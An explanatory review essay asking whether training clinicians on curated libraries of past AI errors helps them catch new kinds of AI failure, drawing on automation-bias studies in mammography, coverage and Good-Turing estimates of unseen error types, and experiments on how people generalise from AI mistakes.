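# Whether training people on known AI failures helps them catch new types of failure

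## What error-exposure training is and what counts as a new failure

Error-exposure training prepares people to work with an AI system by showing them cases from a failure library, a curated set of the system's past errors. The trainees, mostly doctors in the proposals so far, work through the cases and get feedback on each one, before they start using the system or while they use it. Teachers hope that someone who has seen the AI fail will notice when it fails again at work.

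A library can only hold errors that people have already found. Hospitals take in new kinds of patients and buy new scanners, and vendors replace their models, so some errors clinicians meet will be unlike any in the training. Any hospital that relies on its staff to catch those errors needs to know whether the training helps with them too.

### One training session

Most of the detailed proposals come from radiology. Alexandra Hodder, a medical student who contributed to a 2025 article for the American College of Radiology, describes a chest X-ray on which the software marks a dense patch as a likely infection when it is really scar tissue from an old operation. In a teaching session, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) would look at the image and the software's mark, decide whether to agree, and explain why. The instructor would then give the correct diagnosis and go through the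 evidence for it, in this case the patient's surgical history and earlier scans. The group would discuss what the software lacked before moving on to the next case.

Other educators propose additional steps. A 2026 review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends that clinicians make their own assessment first. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, want residents to record in a structured log why they accepted or overrode the AI. *From authoring to editing*, a 2026 framework for trainees who check AI-written clinical notes, has trainees rate how thoroughly they think they caught the errors, then shows them how many they caught.

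The choice of cases affects which AI errors trainees see. Hodder imagines a session in which residents review scans that a hospital's AI has flagged for bleeding around the brain. Because the session includes only flagged scans, a resident could do very well in it without ever seeing a haemorrhage that the AI missed.

### Why educators want it

The best recent evidence of harm concerns missed findings. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI product, which marked any region that it scored as suspicious. The researchers had deliberately included cases that the product got wrong: 14 cancers that it missed and 14 cancer-free cases that it marked.

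On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% when they read alone, or about ten cancers, to 39% with the AI, or five or six. Their eyes also came to rest less often with the AI, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47, which fits a less thorough search. The readers had seen the images before, but this is unlikely to explain the fall, because any memory of them should have helped in the second round.

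The AI's false alarms did not do the same damage. On the 14 cancer-free cases that the AI wrongly marked, median specificity (the share that readers correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the AI. Only two did so with it, although the AI had put three marks on the images.

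The study was small and used one vendor's software, and its readers had little experience of working with AI (Hall 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). The 32-point drop applies only when the AI misses a cancer, so it doesn't measure the net effect of AI on screening. In MASAI, a randomised screening trial, AI-supported reading found 244 cancers, compared with 203 for standard double reading (Conti 2026, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). Training is meant to keep that kind of gain while helping readers catch more of the cancers that the AI misses.

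Experience alone does not seem to be enough to catch AI errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly, but only 45.5% when the AI suggested the wrong category. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

### Who recommends it

Hodder's article proposes that hospitals curate libraries of AI misinterpretations alongside their ordinary teaching files. The American College of Radiology published the proposal, but publication doesn't make it College policy. Hodder mentions in a second article that the College runs a registry, Assess-AI, which detects disagreements between the AI and the radiologist. Such a registry would be an obvious source of cases.

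The other prominent call for training came in 2026 from Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, and colleagues. In an experiment published in *European Radiology*, they secretly shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category. Six radiologists followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it before making their own decision. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the team wants structured training on common AI failure modes, and teaching built around cases where human and AI disagree.

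Several groups have made related proposals:

- Four American imaging societies issued a joint syllabus, which Kitamura, Kline and colleagues (2025) set out in *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*. It expects users to know the "distinctly non-human failure modes" of AI but leaves the method of teaching open.
- Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a team of eye doctors and Lufthansa safety staff, suggest simulator sessions that recreate AI failures, each with a debriefing.
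- Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology AI training and assessment*, raise the possibility of UK specialist exams that include cases where the AI is incorrect.
- *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education* (2026) describes a simulation in which instructors plant faults in advance and learners have to find and fix them.

Planted faults need not come from any record of past errors, so that last version is only a cousin of library-based training.

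Enthusiasm for error-exposure training exceeds the evidence for it. Li and colleagues (November 2026) list teaching override skills as an approach that educators have proposed but not evaluated in a randomised trial. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* (Shaikh and Eppich, 2026) recommends deliberately exposing clinicians to AI error and also calls for studies that follow trainees from the simulator into practice.

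### The errors that training targets

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. For example, a doctor might sign off a computer's reading of a heart trace without looking at the trace. The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. In one of Conti's examples, a radiologist worries about faint spikes at the edge of a lesion but reports it as probably benign after seeing that the AI gave it a low malignancy score. A biopsy later finds invasive cancer. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In another of Conti's examples, the AI marks nothing on a mammogram, and the radiologist quickly signs the report as negative and misses a small mass.

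Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both sorts in one experiment. They had 120 medical students prescribe drugs for invented patients, with software that was sometimes right, sometimes wrong and sometimes absent. When the software failed to warn of a dangerous prescription, the students missed the danger in 78% of scenarios, compared with 49% without the software. When it raised a false alert over a safe drug, they withheld the drug in 64% of scenarios, compared with 7% without the software.

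Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. It tends to grow when the system is usually right. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* gives the example of a generally reliable system that confidently predicts a low risk of cancer from an unfamiliar image. The busy clinician does not question the result and stops considering alternatives.

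To help with anything new, the training must produce transfer, which is improvement on cases or failure types that the trainee did not practise. For example, a resident shows transfer if they practise only on false haemorrhage alarms and afterwards catch more of the haemorrhages that the AI misses.

### Four degrees of novelty

A failure can be "new" in several ways, and a result for one may not hold for the others. Suppose a hospital has trained its residents on Hodder's example, in which the software marks surgical scars as pneumonia. The table lists four ways the next error could be new to them, with invented examples.

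| Degree of novelty | What has changed since the training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New case of a taught type | Only the individual case | The software marks another patient's scar as pneumonia |
| 2. Untaught type on the same system | The form of the error | The software misses a faint pneumonia behind the heart |
| 3. Changed patients or equipment | The images that the software receives | The hospital buys a new X-ray machine, and the software begins to mark healthy lungs |
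| 4. Updated or different model | The software itself | A new version handles scars well but overlooks pneumonia in patients with pacemakers |

Kitamura and colleagues warn users about the third degree, in which a change in patients, scanners or imaging protocols can cause a sudden fall in performance. Engineers call this a distribution shift, meaning that the data a model is used on differ from the data it was built on. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane points out that performance may also fall without any visible sign of malfunction. The fourth degree worries Paola Clauser, a Vienna radiologist who wrote an editorial to accompany the mammography study by Taib and colleagues. In the passage that Hall quotes, Clauser argues that even experienced radiologists who have grown used to a good AI may overlook changes after a software update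 to the AI or the mammography machine.

The degrees sort errors by cause, which is not always visible. For example, a new scanner may just make the software miss more masses of the kind that residents have already studied. The old training might work well on these errors because they look familiar, even though their cause is new.

Whether a failure counts as a new type also depends on how researchers define the types. They can count false alarms as one type or divide them into many. A study that trains people on false alarms about scars and tests them on false alarms about healed fractures can report success on an untaught type, though a sceptic might say both belong to the same type. Claims of transfer therefore mean little unless the researchers say how different the taught and untaught types were.

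### What a fair test of transfer needs

In a fair test, researchers first assign people at random to at least three groups. One gets no training about AI errors, one gets only a warning that the AI can be wrong, and one works through actual errors with feedback.

The untrained group is needed because people make mistakes of their own that happen to match the AI's, and these can look like over-reliance. In a 2026 simulation of primary care, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors' first diagnosis agreed with a wrong AI suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations when they could see the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 when the software ran in the background and they could not. The difference was not statistically significant. Ideally the untrained group also spends the same time reading ordinary cases, since extra practice at reading scans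 could by itself make people better at catching errors.

The warned group is there because giving a warning takes almost no effort, and if it works as well as a course, nobody needs the course. Lyell and colleagues told all their students that the alerts were occasionally incorrect and that they should always check the built-in drug reference, but the students still made the errors described above. The experiment had no unwarned group, so we can't tell whether the warning helped at all.

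All three groups then take the same test on cases none of them has seen, with no feedback as they work. The test mixes correct AI advice with errors of both taught and untaught types. Without the correct advice, a trainee could get full marks by rejecting everything.

It is hard to decide how much correct advice to include in a test. Taib and colleagues used a set in which 28 of 60 AI results were wrong, far more than a working hospital would see, and taking such a test may itself teach people to be suspicious. But a realistic error rate requires a much larger test. If the AI errs on 2% of cases, a test needs 1,000 cases to include 20 errors. Most researchers will have to compromise, and it is important that every group gets the same mix of correct and incorrect advice.

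The taught and untaught types also have to be equally hard to catch, or the researchers have to correct for the difference. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected the AI's false alarms on large benign calcium deposits in 63% of cases, on tiny ones in 46%, and on benign masses in 21%. Trainees taught about the large deposits and tested on the masses would seem not to have transferred what they learned, even if they had. Researchers usually address this by teaching half the trainees type A and the other half type B, then testing everyone on both.

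Li and colleagues want trials to record how often learners correctly override the AI and how often they wrongly accept it, and to check whether gains last six to twelve months. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) instead proposes measuring whether users can predict where a language model will err.

If the training transferred, the error-exposed group would catch more errors of untaught types than the warned group, with no matching fall in how often it accepted correct advice. If it did better only on the taught types, trainees would have learned to recognise particular errors. If it rejected more of both right and wrong advice, the researchers would have to measure its discrimination, meaning how well people tell wrong advice from right advice, before they could call that better judgement. To find out whether the training also helps with a new scanner or a new version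 of the model, they would have to test the same trainees again on AI output produced with it.

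## How much of an AI's errors a set of known failures covers

If error-exposure training doesn't transfer to new types of failure, it can only help with the types it covers. How much it helps then depends on how many of the AI's errors belong to those types. The clearest figures come from language models answering exam questions, not from medical AI.

### Coverage and error ratio

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, by Nathan Stringham and colleagues at the University of Utah, gives two formulas for deciding whether a pattern of errors is worth teaching:

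- coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all of the AI's errors
- error ratio = wrong answers within the pattern ÷ right answers within the pattern

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 chest X-rays and gets 100 wrong. Forty of the 1,000 show surgical scars, and the AI gets 16 of those wrong. The pattern "X-rays with surgical scars" then has a coverage of 16% (16 of 100 errors) and an error ratio of 0.67 (16 wrong to 24 right).

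A pattern needs to cover a reasonable share of the AI's errors, and the AI needs to be wrong in a reasonable share of the cases that fit the pattern. "Difficult scans" might cover most of the errors, but if the AI reads most difficult scans correctly, a doctor who distrusted it on all of them would reject a lot of good advice.

The Utah team applied the formulas to MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems sorted by the skill each one tests. They treated a skill as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of its problems wrong. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one skill qualified, and it accounted for 11.2% of the model's errors. For the older GPT-3.5, five skills qualified and together accounted for 37.6%.

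So someone who learned GPT-4o's one pattern perfectly, and never trusted the model on such problems, would still face the other 88.8% of its errors. With GPT-3.5, they would have to learn five patterns, and 62.4% of the errors would remain. These percentages may be slightly too high, because the team excluded one skill with 0% accuracy as an outlier.

The cutoff of 0.5 is a choice, and the team suggests that medicine may need a lower one. Suppose an AI errs on 2% of all scans but on 10% of scans from patients with pacemakers. Pacemakers are clearly a weak spot, yet the error ratio is only 0.11. A lower cutoff would add such patterns to the library and raise its coverage. But doctors would have more patterns to remember, and the AI would still be right on 90% of scans with pacemakers.

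A set of known failures can cover most of a model's errors without teaching people much. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, every maths subject passed the cutoff for GPT-3.5, so the patterns covered 100% of its maths errors. That lesson amounts to "don't use GPT-3.5 for maths", which people could learn without a set of known failures. Two of the health subjects passed, and they accounted for 36.7% of the health errors.

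### Estimating what the library lacks

Coverage describes errors that someone has already logged. To estimate how many future errors will be of types missing from the log, statisticians can use a method that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is:

chance that the next error is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ errors logged

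Suppose a hospital has logged 200 of an AI's errors, and 24 types appear only once in the log. The estimated share of further errors that will be of new types is 24 ÷ 200, or 12%. About 12 of the AI's next 100 errors should therefore be of types not seen in the first 200.

Of the 200 errors in the log, 24 are the only ones of their type. An error picked at random therefore has a 24 in 200 chance of being of a type not found among the other 199. If the next error comes about in the same way as the earlier ones, its chance of being of a new type should be roughly the same.

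New types of error can keep appearing for a long time. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, extended the method so that testers can check the estimate repeatedly and stop when it is low enough. They tried it on about 5,000 real coding sessions by AI agents, and a language model had sorted the failures into 538 categories. About 15% of sessions contained a failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%.

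Known types of failure are easier to forecast than new ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 known ways, and were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. But these forecasts don't cover types of failure outside the 20 categories.

### The estimate depends on how people sort the errors

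The estimate depends on how broadly the hospital defines a type of error. If it treats each of the 200 errors as its own type, every type appears exactly once and the estimate is 100%. If it files them all under "wrong reading", no type appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. The coding study's categories were narrow, averaging fewer than two failed sessions each, which helps explain why new categories kept turning up.

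Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) found in *Blind-Spot Mass* that sorting motion-sensor recordings more finely put a larger share of them into categories with few examples. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 categories, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. They also sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code, and about 95% had codes with fewer than five admissions. These categories are of cases rather than errors, but a library of known errors sorted as finely would also have many errors in categories with few examples.

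As a practical rule, Li, Hays and colleagues suggest that developers count a failure as new if existing fixes would not have prevented it. The equivalent for training would be to count an error as new if people who had studied the library would be no better at catching it. This is the right definition for a hospital, but nobody can apply it without first knowing how far the training transfers.

### Changes and unnoticed errors

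The estimate works only if future errors come from the same source as the logged ones. A new scanner or a model update can produce errors that were impossible before, and nobody can estimate how many from the old log. Li, Hays and colleagues point out that if the rate of new failures can change arbitrarily from one case to the next, past cases carry no information about the next one.

Statisticians can correct for some changes if they know exactly what changed. For example, if children make up 10% of the patients in the log and 40% at a new clinic, a statistician can count each error on a child's scan four times as heavily as before, and each error on an adult's scan two-thirds as heavily. This doesn't help if the log includes no children, or if the AI has changed.

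Small estimates are also less reliable than they look. If every type in a log appears at least twice, the estimate is zero, though an unseen type may still exist. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) cites a proof that no method can estimate such small chances accurately, relative to their size, for every possible mix of common and rare types. The estimate also ignores harm, so a missed aneurysm counts the same as a harmless false alarm.

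Errors that nobody noticed never enter the log, which is a more serious problem for hospitals. If the AI and the radiologist both miss a haemorrhage, nobody has an error to record. A registry of disagreements such as Assess-AI won't include it either, because the two agreed. In the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers working with the AI overlooked more than half of the cancers that it missed. Some errors like these come to light later, when the patient gets worse, but a library built from everyday records will probably contain too few of them. People also need training most on these errors, because they fail to catch them.

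Unnoticed errors can easily make this estimate too low. Suppose that one in five of the AI's errors goes unnoticed, and all of these belong to types nobody has ever caught. In the earlier example, the real chance that the next error is of an unseen type would be about 30%, not 12%. This is the 20% of errors that nobody notices plus 12% of the other 80%.

The remedy is to check cases where nobody suspects an error. Li, Hays and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every failure has some chance of being reliably checked, including failures in sessions that the automatic grader passed. With random checks of this kind, they needed reliable labels for 896 sessions instead of 3,045, but had to run 8,943 sessions in total. Similarly, a hospital could have a specialist re-read a random sample of the scans that both the AI and the radiologist had cleared.

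### Finding the patterns automatically

Even with a good log, someone still has to work out what the errors have in common. Stringham and colleagues tested whether software can do this. They used the maths skills and exam subjects described above as the right answers, and had a language model score how well each generated description matched them, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The model's scores were close to those of a human judge.

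The simplest method did fairly well. The team gave GPT-4o all of a model's wrong answers and asked what they had in common. In seven tests across five models and two exams, the average scores ran from 2.9 to 4.5. A more elaborate method, from *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), groups similar questions and then has a language model describe each group. It never scored above 3.25, and the Utah team warns that descriptions scoring 3 often leave out something important.

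A poor description can make users suspicious of the wrong problems. One known weakness was multiplying and dividing fractions, but one generated description warned about fraction problems, "especially addition and subtraction". The scoring also rewards a method for finding known patterns without penalising it for producing false ones.

### Does teaching the patterns help?

Mozannar and colleagues ran two experiments on this, with opposite results. In the first, people decided whether blurred photographs taken from cars showed a traffic light, with advice from an image-recognition model that was right 79% of the time. In each lesson, they judged a photograph, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then saw a description of the group the photograph came from, with more examples and the AI's accuracy on that group. People who had these lessons then scored 82.6% on new photographs,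 compared with 77.2% for people who had the AI's advice but no lessons. The difference was statistically significant, with about 50 people in each condition.

However, the descriptions may not explain the improvement. Another group scored 80.4% after a shorter course with practice and feedback but no descriptions, using examples picked by a different method. The 2.2-point gap between the two courses could be due to chance. Some of the descriptions were too vague to be much use. One was "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car.

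Trained participants chose to use the AI's answer 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% without lessons, so the lessons didn't simply make people suspicious. This makes sense, because the lessons covered the AI's strengths as well as its weaknesses.

In the second experiment, people answered MMLU exam questions with GPT-3.5's help. They scored 74.4% with lessons and 75.0% without, so the lessons made no real difference. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5 was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, and because its explanations sometimes already revealed its uncertainty.

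Stringham and colleagues add that the measure could hide a benefit. Someone may correctly judge that the AI is likely to be wrong about a statistics question but still be unable to answer it. The lesson has then worked, but the score stays the same. This objection is weaker in radiology, where the user can usually read the scan without help.

### A second look at the exam questions

To get around this problem, the Utah team repeated the exam experiment, but participants only had to say whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They no longer had to answer the questions. The lessons used the same descriptions as the 2023 experiment.

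The team first tried to recruit participants online, but most pilot participants misunderstood the task or didn't take it seriously, so the team recruited people they knew, mainly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Twenty people judged 20 questions, took the lessons, and then judged the same questions again in a different order.

Eighteen of the 20 improved. The average score rose by 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which researchers usually call a large effect. People without graduate training in computer science gained 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those with it gained 0.11.

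But there was no control group. Everyone took the lessons and had already seen the questions once, so some of the improvement could come from trying them again or from understanding the task better.

Five of the questions matched none of the taught patterns. Accuracy on these rose from 0.00 to 0.63. The paper's appendix suggests that the right answer to these questions was "uncertain", so participants got them right by recognising that no lesson applied, whether or not the AI was wrong. This skill is useful, but it differs from catching a new type of error, and participants failed to show it in the other 37% of cases.

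These questions may also account for much of the main result. If they counted as five of the 20 questions in the total, they alone would have raised the average score by about 0.16.

The results by subject are more informative. The paper reports gains on ten subjects and falls on four, but one of the ten is the group of questions with no matching pattern. Of the 14 real subjects, the lessons mentioned eight, and accuracy rose on all eight, by between 0.13 and 0.74. The other six went as follows:

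| Subject not mentioned in the lessons | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Business ethics | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| High school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Anatomy | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| High school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Stringham and colleagues think that participants applied the lessons too broadly. Participants had learned that the AI was good at sociology, and they seem to have decided that moral scenarios were similar enough for the lesson to apply. They predicted 16 failures on moral scenarios before the lessons and only three afterwards. On machine learning and statistics, they probably made the opposite mistake, applying a warning about calculations to questions that the AI could answer.

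There were few judgements per subject, with only about 25 on moral scenarios in each round, and the team looked for an explanation after seeing the results. Still, practice alone would not easily explain why accuracy rose on every subject the lessons covered and fell on most of the others. A hospital that teaches its staff where an AI is strong and weak could make them worse at judging it on cases that only resemble the ones they studied.

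## How people generalise from the failures they are shown

People can apply a lesson too broadly, as participants in the Utah study seem to have done, or fail to apply one that would have helped. Which happens depends on which new cases remind them of old ones. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) models this mathematically, based on cognitive science research suggesting that people make decisions by recalling similar past experiences.

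### When a lesson applies

In the model, a person faces a new case and either lets the AI decide or decides alone. Each case from the training carries a lesson, which is either "let the AI decide" or "decide for yourself". The person then goes through four steps:

1. **Compare.** K(new, taught) measures how similar the new case seems to a taught case. A higher K means more similar.
2. **Filter.** Each taught case has a threshold, γ. The case counts only if K(new, taught) > γ.
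3. **Vote.** If any taught cases pass, they vote, and more similar cases get more weight. Share for the AI = total K of the passing cases that favour the AI ÷ total K of all passing cases. The person lets the AI decide if the share is above one half.
4. **Fall back.** If no taught case passes, the person does whatever they would have done without training. In the simplest version, they let the AI decide if their own chance of error is at least ε, which could be the AI's error rate.

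Suppose the similarity between two cases is K = exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them, so identical cases have a K of 1. A resident has studied Hodder's example, in which the software marks a surgical scar as an infection, and has learned to decide for herself on such scans. She applies this lesson to a new X-ray only if its similarity to Hodder's example reaches 0.6. At a distance of 0.5, K is 0.78, so she uses the lesson. At a distance of 1.0, K is 0.37, so she falls back on her prior belief.

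The vote can override the closest case. Suppose the X-ray at distance 0.5 is also near two scans that the AI read correctly, at distances 0.6 and 0.7, with K values of 0.70 and 0.61. If their thresholds are also 0.6, the share for the AI is (0.70 + 0.61) ÷ (0.78 + 0.70 + 0.61), or 63%. The resident follows the AI even though the most similar case she knows is a failure. If the training included many ordinary cases that look much like a rare failure, they can easily outweigh it in the same way.

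### What the model implies for an untaught failure

If an untaught failure resembles nothing in the training, the model predicts that the resident will do what she would have done before the course. She may still catch the error if she is confident in her own reading, because she will keep it. But when she is unsure, she will let the AI decide, and the training will not protect her if the AI also fails on scans that she finds hard.

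When a new type of failure resembles one that people were taught, the old lesson transfers and helps them catch it. But the new failure may instead resemble a case that the AI got right. Suppose a new version of the software misses pneumonia in patients with pacemakers. If these scans look like the ordinary pneumonias that the old version read correctly during the course, the resident would trust the AI more than if she had never been trained.

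The model also assumes that training doesn't change the prior belief, which may be wrong. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five had errors. Participants then bid to use the tool on further diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The new tasks were of the same kind as the old ones, so bidding less was sensible. But if seeing more failures also lowers people's trust in the AI on unrelated tasks, training could affect how they handle failures they weren't taught about, mainly by making them rely on the AI less.

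Researchers can at least measure people's prior beliefs about an AI. Before designing their 2023 lessons on using an AI to spot traffic lights, Mozannar and colleagues recorded how 25 people used it without any lessons. They then searched for groups of photographs where those people's habits led to mistakes, and built the lessons around those groups. Their method assumes that people keep their old habits on all other photographs.

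### Lessons that reach too far or not far enough

As the threshold rises, a lesson carries over to fewer of the loosely similar cases, and eventually only to near copies. The table shows this for the formula above.

| Threshold | How far the lesson reaches | New case at distance 0.5 | New case at distance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (loose) | 1.10 | Uses the lesson | Uses the lesson |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | Uses the lesson | Falls back on prior belief |
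| 0.9 (tight) | 0.32 | Falls back on prior belief | Falls back on prior belief |

With a loose threshold, the resident might distrust the software on every cloudy patch, including the many that really are infections, while with a tight one she might distrust it only on scars from the operation in the example. The right threshold depends on which other cases the AI gets wrong, and she can't tell that from a single case.

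Mozannar and colleagues estimated how much wrong thresholds matter by simulating learners who followed the model exactly. These learners were more accurate than the AI on average but relied on it too much. Without lessons, their accuracy was 16.7 percentage points below the best achievable. Lessons on thirty well-chosen cases cut the gap to 6.4 points. When the researchers added random errors to the thresholds, so that an intended 0.6 could fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, the gap was 9.7 points. The errors therefore removed about a third of the benefit, though results varied a good deal between runs.

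The team also proved that, in the model, a simple way of choosing cases achieves at least 63% of the improvement that the best possible set of the same size would give. At each step, the teacher adds whichever case in a pool most reduces the learner's errors. But the proof assumes that learners never apply a lesson to a case in the pool where it would be wrong. It also counts errors only on that pool, so it guarantees nothing about failures outside it.

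### An experiment with untaught topics

The team then tried the lessons on three groups of 50 people recruited online. Participants answered questions about short Wikipedia passages, either by typing an answer or by pressing a button to let an AI answer. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was always right on some of the 11 topics (which included plants, films and politics) and always wrong on the rest.

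One group first worked through nine questions, each from a different topic, which left two topics untaught. After answering each question, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They also saw two other questions, one just inside the area where the lesson held and one just outside it, and a list of typical words from similar questions. They then wrote the lesson in their own words.

Only 25 of the 50 people drew the right lessons, such as "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants." Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature. For example, one person concluded that the AI was bad at comparing media release dates, when it was bad at questions about films in general. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant.

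Everyone then answered 15 test questions without feedback, and the AI was wrong on eight of them. The score, from 0 to 100, measured how closely the words of an answer matched those of the correct answer. The table gives average scores on the questions that people handed to the AI, with 95% confidence intervals. A higher score means that people were better at choosing when to rely on the AI.

| Group | Nine taught topics | Two untaught topics |
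|---|---|---|
| With lessons | 51.4 (±4.9) | 43.0 (±17.2) |
| Without lessons | 57.8 (±5.2) | 56.7 (±18.8) |

The trained group did worse on the untaught topics, as one would expect if the lessons helped only where they applied. But the intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Judging from the averages, only about one test question in ten came from an untaught topic, so the 43.0 is based on roughly 35 answers.

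Comparing the two groups is also unfair, because only the people without lessons could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. They could reject an answer that looked wrong, or press the button to save typing when they agreed with it. The experiment therefore can't show whether the lessons made people worse on untaught topics or had no effect on them. That would have required an untrained group that couldn't see the AI's answers either.

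The lessons did help on the questions that people chose to answer themselves. The trained group scored 67.6 on these, compared with 57.6 for the group without lessons, a statistically significant difference. Overall, the two groups scored almost the same, at 58.2 and 57.6.

Knowing the right lesson was not enough to make people follow it. The 25 participants who had drawn the right lessons could reread them during the test, yet they scored only 53.4 on the questions they gave to the AI, compared with the roughly 47 they would have scored by choosing those questions at random. They scored nine points higher overall than the other trained participants, but careful readers probably write better lessons and give better answers anyway.

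A real AI would probably have been harder to learn about. The researchers first examined a leading question-answering model and found only a few small areas where it was unusually weak. They then built the simulated AI to make errors on clear topics, so that they could check whether each lesson was right. Half the participants still missed the pattern.

### People judge similarity by human standards

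In the model, K is how similar two cases seem to the person. The teacher can't observe this directly, so Mozannar and colleagues used a language model's measure of similarity to choose cases. Cases that seem similar to the person or the language model may still differ in whether the AI gets them wrong.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. This fits the idea that people rely on their prior beliefs when nothing similar comes to mind.

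People seem to generalise more widely from an AI's failures than from its successes. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when seeing an AI's answer to one question would change people's minds about whether it could answer another. For random pairs of questions, the predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In Mozannar's terms, people may set looser thresholds for lessons about failure, and so apply them to more cases. These figures are predictions from survey answers, and each participant saw only one answer before revising, so a full training course might have a different effect.

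How similar two tasks seem to people can also be a poor guide to whether an AI will get both right. In one example from the survey, people saw Llama-2, a language model from Meta, correctly work out each player's position in a football puzzle. They became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it failed. The two puzzles are practically the same task for a person, so almost any sensible threshold for similarity would have led people to generalise from one to the other.

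People also judge AI by what humans find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 414 school maths problems and found that its success was unrelated to how hard the problems were for people. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. They lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

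The same researchers found a similar effect with a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed parents and expecting parents wrong answers that other parents had rated as equally useless. Some were understandable misreadings of the question, like explaining where to install a car seat to someone who asked which brand to buy. Others were strange, like answering that question with advice on baby food. Trust fell 75% more after the strange errors, although the chatbot was highly accurate overall.

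However, Anthis and colleagues expected the same pattern in their diagram experiment and mostly didn't find it. People bid an average of 23 cents after seeing errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after seeing errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones. Participants saw ten attempts in order of difficulty, which made the pattern of errors easy to spot. Perhaps people judge AI by what humans find difficult mainly when they have little other information.

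Clinicians given error-exposure training may remember the bizarre failures and generalise from those. An AI mistaking a coat button for a tumour is a memorable teaching case, but clinicians can infer little from it about whether the AI misses faint tumours, which human readers also miss.

### Why people overlook a relevant lesson

Psychologists have studied a closely related problem since long before modern AI. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) reports experiments in which people read about a general who wants to capture a fortress but can't send his whole army down one road. He splits it into small groups that arrive from different directions at the same time. The readers then tried to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The matching solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different sides.

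People who had read the story tended to find this solution if they got a hint to use the story. *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, a replication by Bauernschmidt, found that people without the hint did no better than people who had never read the story. They remembered the lesson but didn't think to use it.

This is discouraging for training aimed at new failures. The hint works because the experimenter knows which story is relevant. Nobody can give a radiologist that kind of hint about a failure nobody has anticipated. A hospital could remind her to think back to the course, but she would still have to recognise which case mattered.

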